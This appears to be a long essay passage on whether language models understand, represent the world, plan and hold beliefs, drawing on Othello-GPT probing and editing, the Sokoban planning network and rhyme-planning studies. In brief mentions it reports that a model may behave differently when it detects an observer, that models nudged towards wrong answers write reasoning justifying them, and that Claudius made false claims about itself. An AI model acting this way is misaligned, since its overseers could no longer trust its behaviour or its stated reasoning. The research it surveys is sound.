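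A bigger difficulty is that the formal definition treats every wrong answer as a misunderstanding. A person who understands sonnets may still miscount a line, and teachers treat that as a slip. Models can also slip for reasons that don't apply to people. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", so a model may have trouble with sounds and syllables without having the wrong idea of a rhyme or a haiku. Tokenisation wouldn't explain failures in game theory, though.

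A similar dispute arose over tests of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In one classic task, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to predict what she thinks is inside. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often failed to take into account that she could now see the popcorn. But Keller and Eisenmann describe later work in which many such errors disappeared once researchers spelled out what transparency implied. Those models could represent the person's belief but had failed to infer that she could see into the bag. The original failure did show a gap in understanding, but it concerned transparency rather than belief.

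All seven models in the Potemkin study are now out of date, but two tests of related abilities in newer models suggest that the underlying problem remains. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave models observations from an invented world where force equals mass times velocity, so that they couldn't just recite the familiar law, force equals mass times acceleration. Claude passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini one, though five trials each are too few to rank the models reliably. In four trials, Gemini read the familiar law into the observations. GPT-5.5 always found the right rules, but in three trials it wrote them down in a redundant, disorganised form. Gemini seems to have relied on familiar answers, whereas GPT-5.5 seems to have understood the invented world but explained it badly.

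*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) compared how well models solved a formal problem with how well they solved it when it was presented as science. In the formal version, Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended solution every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 92% of cases, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 73%. The scientific presentation affected the Claude models more than the GPT models, so a model can be better at one form of a problem and still be more easily affected by a change of wording. The researchers warn that the two families differ in training and ability, so the comparison doesn't show what causes the difference.

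### Four senses of understanding

Recent surveys of language models discuss several senses of "understanding". In the least demanding sense, a system understands a subject if it performs well across the full range of relevant tasks. Block's table would understand everything in this sense, while the models in the Potemkin study understood many concepts only in part. This sense helps people decide whether to rely on a system, but it does not distinguish grasping something from merely producing the right output.

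In another sense, understanding requires grounding, which is a connection between the system's words or inner states and the things they are about. The octopus lacks this connection, however well it talks. Grounding doesn't guarantee good performance, since a toddler who has had plenty of contact with dogs can still call a cow a dog.

People may also mean the experience of understanding, such as when a sentence in a foreign language suddenly makes sense. Searle's story is persuasive partly because readers imagine the man's experience of seeing only squiggles. Millière and Buckner treat consciousness separately from meaning and representation, which makes sense because a student can feel strongly that she has understood a proof and then discover that she hasn't.

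Finally, a system might understand something by having an inner model of it, a structure that mirrors how the thing works and that the system uses to produce its answers. Block's table has no such structure, although its answers are perfect. A language model might have one, even though its training began with predicting text. But it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system has an inner model or a good enough collection of shortcuts, so researchers have looked inside networks such as Othello-GPT.

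## Othello-GPT: does a network trained on move lists represent the board?

Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the model's internals to find out whether it had learned to track the board anyway.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but a disc may change colour many times after being placed, so working out the colours means following the whole game.

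The team trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 "words", one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The network had to predict the next word. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. A second copy, trained on roughly 110,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5% of the time.

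There are far too many possible games for the network to memorise them all. To check that it was not relying on memorised games, the team trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. When tested on games it could not have seen, this copy still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

### Reading the board from the network's activity

After each move, every layer of the eight-layer network contains 512 numbers. Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty using only the numbers from one layer. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the numbers, whereas a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. The table gives the share of squares that the best probe of each kind got wrong. A probe that always predicted "empty" would get about 47% wrong.

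| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. The linear probes did so badly that the team concluded the network's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes can detect this almost perfectly. This is a sensible way to store the board because the same rule then determines the legal moves for both players. But a black disc changes category from one turn to the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights can't pick out black. A probe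 that could tell occupied squares from empty ones but guessed every colour would get about 24% wrong, close to the error rate of the linear probes trained to detect colour.

The result holds for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

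### Why editing the board matters more

A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains enough information to work out the board. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could happen even if the network did not represent the board. Its activity might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the position itself. The untrained network's results are some evidence against this, because its activity also preserves some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe recovered little from it. But the trained network might still contain the board in a form that it never uses.

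Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity in the middle of a game and watched what it did next. Suppose that E6 is white and they want the network to treat it as black. They adjust the numbers in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the layer's activity, p(x) is the board that the probe decodes from it, and B′ is the same board with E6 turned black. L measures the difference between the two boards, and α sets the size of the step. The team kept adjusting x until the probe's output matched B′. Later layers partly undid the change, apparently because they still received unedited information from earlier in the network, so the team repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

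After this procedure, the network's predictions changed to fit the edited board. If the probe had been working out the board by itself, the procedure would have changed the probe's output but not the network's moves. The team tested 1,000 positions that could occur in a game. If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, they took the nine moves that the network rated most likely and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 is about one wrong move in every seventeen boards.

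The most telling trials used 1,000 further boards that no legal game can reach, and the average error was 0.06. Because no list of legal moves leads to these boards, the edits can't merely have made the network behave as if it had read a different list. The network must be able to work out legal moves from the contents of the squares.

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) used a much simpler edit than earlier ones, moving the network's activity along the directions that linear probes had found. The network then predicted the edited board's legal moves almost perfectly.

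### From information to representation

Goldstein and Levinstein use the experiment as a test case for philosophical theories of representation. One tradition, which includes Dretske, requires an inner state to carry information about the thing it represents. Some philosophers define carrying information as making a fact certain, and others as only making it more likely. A good probe is evidence that the state carries information under any of these definitions. Carrying information is a weak requirement, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Fodor also required the state to cause behaviour, and the edits are evidence that it does.

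Fodor also requires that the state cause behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Othello-GPT does draw consequences from the board, even when the board is impossible. But Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that this is enough, because Othello's rules work like a grammar, allowing some moves and forbidding others, and applying them is very different from understanding how physical things affect one another. For broader evidence they cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on the output of processes with hidden states. The networks' activity came to record how likely each hidden state was. It also contained information about the future that the networks did not need to predict the next symbol.

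According to structural theories, relations among the inner states should also mirror relations among the things represented, as they do on a map. The evidence for this in Othello-GPT is modest. When Li and colleagues plotted the weights their probes used for each square, neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, in roughly the shape of the board, but a jumbled version of the grid also appeared in the untrained network. The evidence is clearer in Llama-2, where Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the model's activity that correspond to where places are and when events happened.

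Goldstein and Levinstein also count training as the kind of selection that teleosemantics requires. They conclude that language models represent the world, though they allow that some of their conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little. The strongest evidence for Othello-GPT is that its moves depend on the contents of the squares. It is harder to say what those contents are about. The random games were never played on a physical board, so the world that the network represents is the abstract position that the rules define.

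### What would make it a belief

A state can represent something without being a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Roughly, such a state marks sentences as true or false and affects what the model writes.

Their first requirement is accuracy. The state should be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, however. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with impressive accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set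 of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

Coherence requires the states to be consistent with one another. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that it isn't, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the belief. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. But other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, cohere in much the same way as truth.

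Uniformity means the same encoding should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Finally, the model must use the state to produce its output.

Othello-GPT's board representation does well on accuracy and use, but whether it is uniform depends on how we read it. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a code that reverses from one subject to another as two codes. The network's code reverses at every turn if we read it as black and white, but stays the same throughout the game if we read it as "mine" and "yours". Even then, it covers only one subject. The representation is weakest on coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein want belief to extend to logical combinations, and nobody has shown that the network can represent that either C4 or D5 is black without representing which one.

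In a less demanding sense of the word, Othello-GPT arguably does have beliefs about the position, because its internal representation of the board can be wrong and still guide its moves. After an edit to that representation, the network chooses its next move as if E6 were black, although the moves played left it white. These beliefs would be very limited, since the network uses the board only to choose moves.

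### Many local rules

In 2024, researchers who examined the network's internals found what looked like a large collection of rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is, in effect, that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to the other player. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 doesn't belong to the other player, but later layers usually correct the error. Othello has 1,036 disc patterns that make a move legal, and single neurons in just three layers could detect 75% of them almost perfectly. Some neurons responded mainly to how far the game had gone, which is useful because corner squares are rarely playable early on.

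The researchers' best guess was that the network has only such rules, though they couldn't exclude a more compact method alongside them. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make the network less like a mind, since it doesn't apply a few general principles to what it represents. Other networks do find compact methods. One, which learned to add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, first memorised examples, then switched to a general method that places the numbers around a circle.

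But the local rules aren't evidence that the network fails to represent the board. Some of them work out who owns which squares, and others use the result to find legal moves, so the second group depends on a representation of the board. The network's design also makes local rules hard to avoid. Following a game move by move can take up to 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. Even a tidy program for finding legal moves runs a long series of local checks.

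### A good driver with a bad map

A network can also predict very well without representing the situation correctly. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a network has to name a column that still has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random will be right in over 99% of positions without using any information about the position. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to show that the share of a network's predicted moves that are legal is a poor measure of whether it has a world model, an inner structure that mirrors part of the world and can be used to predict it.

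"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two better tests of whether a network represents the board. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should allow some continuation after one that it doesn't allow after the other. That continuation may be many moves long, so checking only the next move can easily miss the difference.

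The team tried this on networks trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks proposed were possible, and they usually found the shortest route. Probes also seemed to recover the taxi's current location from the networks' activity. But the networks did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

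The taxi networks' route-finding also broke down when the researchers introduced detours, whereas Tolman's rats passed a similar test by taking shortcuts they had never practised. This failure counts against the networks because getting around a blocked street is one of the main things a map is good for. A distorted map alone would not count against them, since people get around cities with inaccurate maps.

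The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed both tests, but the version trained on championship games failed. So a network can predict the next move correctly 95% of the time and still lack a coherent representation of the board. The random-game version was trained on far more games, and random play reaches many positions that experts avoid, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

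### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets because he had worked out that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force law that explains them.

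They trained it on simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately even in systems it had never seen. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its path. A physicist who knew Newton's law would need very few examples to do this. The network predicted the forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's. The formula also changed with the solar systems the researchers used.

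The method behind this test, which the team calls an inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a small amount of new information. In Othello, for instance, the researchers label every possible board 0 or 1 at random, train the network further on a few labelled games, and see how it labels the rest. They score the results in two ways:

R-IB = P(same label | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same label | different boards)

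A network that relies on the board should score highly both on treating games with the same board alike and on distinguishing games with different boards. A network that gives every game the same label gets full marks on the first measure and zero on the second. The Othello networks tended to treat two games alike if they had the same legal next moves, even when the boards were different.

This result and the editing experiments can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Li's edits show that the network works out legal moves from its representation of the board. The new task shows what the network relies on when it has to learn something else, which may be the legal moves it has already worked out. In Li's experiment, the best probes got 4.6% of squares wrong when reading the board from the last layer, compared with 1.7% from the layer before it. By the last layer, the network may have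 kept mainly what it needs for its next move. It would then represent the board but be unable to readily use that representation for new purposes. This limit matters more for belief than for representation, because someone who believes that a shop is closed can use the belief to plan a route, answer a question or win a bet.

The orbit result also leaves open whether the network had a model of the solar system. The network did not learn Newton's mechanics, but Kepler modelled the solar system without a law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) asks why the earlier network did not learn the forces despite training on as many as 20 billion tokens. It argues that inductive biases, the tendencies to generalise in one way and not another, guide which world model such a network learns. If so, the failure is partly due to how the researchers set up the network, and may not be a general limit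 on learning by prediction.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in cases like the taxi networks, the representations may be present but extremely complex and dependent on context. This is possible, but a representation that changes with every task isn't uniform, and uniformity was one of Levinstein's requirements for belief. The same suggestion could also be used to explain away almost any failure.

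### Whether looking inside can settle the matter

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside language models because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work on them. For example, people reveal their beliefs by how they bet, but this test doesn't work on a model because it can't collect winnings. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person.

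Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this puts too much trust in evidence from inside the network. They criticise the common practice of listing the features of a belief, searching the network for a state that has them, and concluding that the state is a belief. One problem is that researchers find only what they look for. Probes for black and white gave very different results on Othello-GPT from probes for "mine" and "yours", and a probe for truth might be detecting what experts widely believe.

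Their main objection concerns states that resemble beliefs, such as acceptance. Someone planning a party may believe that only twenty people will come but accept, for planning purposes, that thirty will, and buy food for thirty. Acceptance guides action, fits with the person's other assumptions and can concern any subject, so it could meet much the same requirements as belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes the two by how they change: belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. To find out which state a system has, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the system does.

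Friedman and Duede want research on language models to start from behaviour, by varying the prompts, the tools and the earlier conversation. They draw a parallel with neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and researchers had studied their brains using signals that covered the whole fish. The researchers realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they used those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede don't reject work on models' insides, but they doubt that it is even the larger part of explaining the models.

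A representationalist can accept much of this. Li's team already relied on behaviour, since it judged its edits by the moves the network then made. The confusion over black and white is less damaging than it looks, because later researchers found and corrected it. And even if we need behaviour as evidence for a belief, it doesn't follow that the belief consists in behaviour, just as doctors need symptoms to identify an infection that is itself inside the patient.

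The same reply applies to acceptance. Researchers could raise the stakes in a conversation and check whether the model's inner state changes or only its answer. If the state stays the same while the answer becomes more cautious, the state looks more like a belief. Current probes can't do this, as Friedman and Duede say, but the experiment would combine internal and behavioural evidence. Behaviour alone would show only that the answer had changed.

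Friedman and Duede are right that nobody can identify an inner state as a belief without knowing what it does across many situations. But behaviour can mislead. Block's lookup table would pass any test of conversation, and Friedman and Duede themselves warn that a model may behave differently when it detects an observer. In such cases, more observation of the same kind may not help, so researchers have good reason to look inside the system.

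## Machines that plan, and the order in which they came to do it

Othello-GPT tracks the current state of the board. A planner must also represent what would happen if it took a given action, and use that to choose what to do. Artificial systems have come to plan in at least three ways. Engineers built look-ahead into game programs such as AlphaZero. A network that pushes boxes around a grid learned to look ahead through training on reward, and language models learned to do so to a limited extent through training on text.

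### Look-ahead that the designers built in

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess, shogi and Go by combining a neural network with a search. For any position, the network estimates who is likely to win and how promising each legal move looks. The search starts from the current position and follows a line of imagined moves, using the game's rules to work out each new position. At every step it favours moves that have turned out well so far, that the network rates highly, or that it has rarely tried. When the search comes to a position it hasn't reached before, it uses the network's estimate of who is likely to win to update the score of every move that led there. After following many such lines, AlphaZero plays the move it has explored most.

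The program learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that the moves it suggests before searching come closer to the moves the search selects, and its predictions of who will win come closer to the results of the games. The improved network then makes the next search better.

AlphaZero meets even the strict standard for Dennett's third floor, because it works out the consequences of its moves before it makes them. DeepMind's engineers supplied the rules and the search, so it didn't learn to look ahead. It was already searching in its first game, when the network's estimates were still random.

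### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull the boxes, so a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained on this game by "model-free" reinforcement learning. The network earned points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing levels, but it was not given a model of what its moves would do or a procedure for searching through them. It solved 99% of new levels of the easier kind, compared with 84% for a system with built-in simulation of future moves.

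Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. When they made the network stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level, its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A giant lookup table like Block's would gain nothing from waiting, so the test rules out that explanation, but it doesn't show what the network was doing with the extra time.

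Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted a system as a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. For each square of the grid, they trained probes to predict from which direction the player would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the puzzle itself, so their success didn't come simply from solving the puzzle themselves.

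When the researchers drew the predictions on the grid as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the researchers could watch the routes change. In one level, the network first laid out an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box to a different target. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers held the player still for five moves, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

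The team then altered the network's plans. They designed levels that had a short solution route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the stored numbers for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also used patterns from probes with random weights. The table gives the success rates on 200 levels of each kind.

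| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random pattern | Box takes long route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, but their results varied widely. The edits are strong evidence that the network acts on the plans it forms. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which a better route replaced a worse one.

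In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside the network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. They also showed that training had encouraged the network to make the player pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra computing time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the planning mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a route from square to square, while negative values mark the obstacles. The network had therefore acquired part of a model of what its actions cause, even though its training method is called "model-free".

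### Choosing the rhyme before the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line of a couplet. Language models produce text one word or piece of a word at a time, so it could have improvised the line and found a rhyme only at the end. The team gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and it replied that his hunger was "like a starving rabbit". They used a method that breaks a network's activity into simpler patterns, called features, and labels each by what activates it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

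When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit". The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme. The team then took 25 poems at random and injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word, even though the word usually didn't rhyme. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". The team also tried injecting "green" at other points in the rabbit poem, but it had an effect only at the line break.

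Lindsey's team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. They and others have since looked for the same ability in models whose weights are public.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if an inner state causes it to write a particular word or idea later and also causes it to make the text before it fit. For example, a model that is going to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" should first write "an". In a set of such sentences, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, whereas the smallest versions always wrote "a". Features for words like "accountant"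 were active before the model chose the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely.

The same models planned much less in couplets. By changing features at the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models end the second line with a chosen new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original line's words did. The models seemed to start the second line without much of a plan, then look back for the rhyme near the end.

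Maar and colleagues are more optimistic. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to complete what was left. All 23 models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. The two teams used different measures, and a line can make its rhyme slightly more likely without the model having chosen a word in advance.

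Whether a model has planned a rhyme also depends on where it gets the rhyme from. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem with another rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, hardly ever did. Those models were still taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which requires no planning.

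Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning, can write out their plans before they answer. Bush and colleagues compare their network's revised routes with how one such model, DeepSeek-R1, corrects itself in its written reasoning. But the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. Later work found the same in reasoning models. In these cases the model seems to have settled on the answer first and written towards it, much as Claude wrote towards "rabbit".

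Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may lead models to plan more. While a model learns to predict text, training always shows it the correct next word, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from whatever it wrote. The hypothesis is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

### What a devaluation test would show

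By Heyes and Dickinson's criterion, a goal-directed action depends on both a desire and a belief, and outcome devaluation tests the desire. Reinforcement learning offers a simple explanation of why a habit would fail this test. Suppose a lever delivers food on nine presses out of ten, and the food is worth 1 to the animal. The simplest kind of learner stores a single value for pressing and corrects it after every press, where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning:

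new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

After many presses the value settles around 0.9. If the food then becomes disgusting and is worth −1, the stored value stays at 0.9 until the learner presses again and gets the food. A learner with a model stores the chance of food separately from its worth:

value of pressing = chance of food × worth of food

As soon as the food becomes disgusting, this value falls to −0.9, and the learner has no reason to press. Adams's lightly trained rats behaved like the second learner, and his heavily trained rats behaved like the first.

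If AlphaZero's engineers changed the rules of chess so that a player who delivers checkmate loses, the program would probably look goal-directed near the end of a game and habitual in the opening. Near the end, its search would reach checkmates, score them under the new rule and avoid them at once. In the opening, the search would seldom reach that far, so the program would rely on its network's estimates. Until further training corrected them, those estimates would still favour positions that used to win.

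Researchers can't use the usual form of the test on the Sokoban network. Reward shaped its weights during training, but afterwards its only input is the puzzle, so they have no way to signal that a box on a target has become worthless. The network does better on the belief half of the criterion, because it contains part of a model of what its moves do and changes its plan when walls appear or disappear. To test the desire half, researchers could train a network on two kinds of target and then have it learn outside the puzzle that one kind had lost its value. If its planned routes changed before it next reached a target of that kind, it would meet the criterion much as the lightly trained rats did.

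It is easy to tell a language model that an outcome has lost its value, but harder to interpret its response. *Technical Report* (2025) describes tests in which language model agents managed a simulated share portfolio, and in some runs their goal switched between high profits and low emissions. At the end, some agents stated a hybrid of the two goals, such as a balanced portfolio. Keeping part of the old goal looks a little like habit. But the agents were told directly what to pursue, whereas Adams's rats had to combine two things they had learned separately.

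The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He also argues that those which search ahead using a model of their surroundings can reasonably be said to act for reasons. AlphaZero fits that description. The Sokoban network may fit it too, if it doesn't matter whether engineers wrote the search or training produced it.

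### Whether the stages hold for any mind

In Dennett's order, learning from reward comes before planning, and the use of culture comes last. The Sokoban network fits the first part. Bush and colleagues found that its plans took shape during training on reward, at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra thinking time. AlphaZero, however, was planning before it had learned anything. Companies train language models on the written record of human culture first, and on reward and long tasks only afterwards. Maar and colleagues found signs of preparing for a rhyme even in models that had not yet had this later training.

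The discussion under Kokotajlo's post on his six levels shows that machines are hard to place. One reader put AlphaZero at level 5, where a creature learns from experience how to think, and thought that the right prompt could get GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to level 4, where a creature imagines plans. The reader put most people at levels 4 and 5. Kokotajlo had expected humans to be at level 6, though he thought they did most of their thinking at lower levels. They disagreed mainly because the reader had assumed that level 6 required both of its abilities, while Kokotajlo required only one. He counted anyone who copied a way of thinking from others, as he had done when he learned about decision theory from books.

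Neither AlphaZero nor GPT-3 fits neatly on the scale. AlphaZero has learned which moves are worth searching, which is a reason to put it at level 5. But unlike creatures at level 3, it never imitated anyone, because it learned only from games against itself. GPT-3 learned from text in which people reason in many different ways, so its training data included material from the top of the scale. But unlike creatures at level 2, it never tried an action and received a reward for it while it was learning to predict that text.

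On one reading, these cases show that the order is only a fact about evolution on Earth, since planning itself does not seem to require learning from reward first. Animals had to evolve whatever abilities they used, and none could learn from text until some had evolved the ability to write. Engineers can write a search algorithm themselves or start by training a network on a billion pages of text.

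On the other reading, the machines borrow from stages that humans had already gone through. The people who wrote GPT-3's training text had learned from rewards and punishments, made plans and taught one another, and the model was trained on the results. This fits the fact that models have been much slower to develop hidden planning than written planning. Human text is full of written plans, which a model can imitate if someone prompts it well, but a finished poem doesn't show how the poet chose the rhyme. The borrowing also has a limit here, because although people supplied the rhymes, training had to produce whatever mechanism the model uses to prepare for them.

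The second reading may also rule out any machine as a counterexample to Dennett's order, because people make every artificial system and their earlier learning would always count. A better test would be a system that depended as little as possible on human planning. The Sokoban network comes closest, since people gave it a puzzle, a reward and a general-purpose design but no solutions to copy. It learned from reward and came to plan, which is consistent with Dennett's order. However, it had nothing but reward to learn from, so this shows that learning from reward can lead to planning but doesn't show that planning requires it.

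Humans may not fit the order very well either, because much of their long-range planning could come from culture. A teenager who starts comparing universities in her last year of school may do so because other people do it at that age and have told her the steps, rather than because she has worked out that it is the best way to reach her goals. If many human plans are like this, then learning from others comes before some kinds of planning in people too, and a language model that learns to plan from text is less of an exception to Dennett's order than it seems.

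## Do chat assistants have beliefs and desires?

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant whether it would rather edit a poem or tidy a spreadsheet, and it picks the poem. If a colleague gave that answer, most people would conclude that she wanted to edit the poem. Philosophers disagree about whether to conclude the same about the assistant, and about what other evidence they would need.

A single sentence is not enough to show that an assistant has a desire. Goldstein and Levinstein use the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which someone who desires a thing is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines belief by its role in satisfying desires, so each is defined in terms of the other. An assistant that wants to edit the poem should therefore tend to do whatever it believes will get it the poem. Goldstein and Levinstein hold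 that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have stable dispositions of this kind.

### What the assistant's own word is worth

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), the philosopher Henry Shevlin explains why an assistant's remarks about its own mind are weak evidence. People constantly write about what they like and want, so a model trained on their writing would produce such remarks whether or not it liked or wanted anything. Assistants also say things about themselves that are plainly false. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie".

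So the remark about the poem can't show whether the assistant has preferences. A model could have preferences and still talk about them only because people do.

### Answering questions as evidence of belief

According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, and that it can know, believe, desire and wonder about things. It also reports their view that observers make sense of a chatbot by attributing a whole set of attitudes and abilities to it at once.

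This approach needs no theory of what goes on inside the machine. When someone tells us where the station is, we ordinarily assume they have a belief about its location, and when someone suggests taking the bus, we assume they want us to get there.

The difficulty is that "answer" can mean two things. It can mean only producing text that fits a question, but Block's giant lookup table does that too, so answering in this sense doesn't establish whether the assistant has beliefs. It can also mean telling someone what one believes, which only a believer can do, so a sceptic will deny that the assistant answers questions in this sense.

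Cappelen and Dever also note that in longer conversations, the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, but survives with language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that a lasting impression could still be mistaken, since a better imitation may produce a stronger illusion. The second reply is better, because people also lose track of what has been said in long conversations. However, it shows only that the impression could be wrong.

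### Many beliefs and one desire

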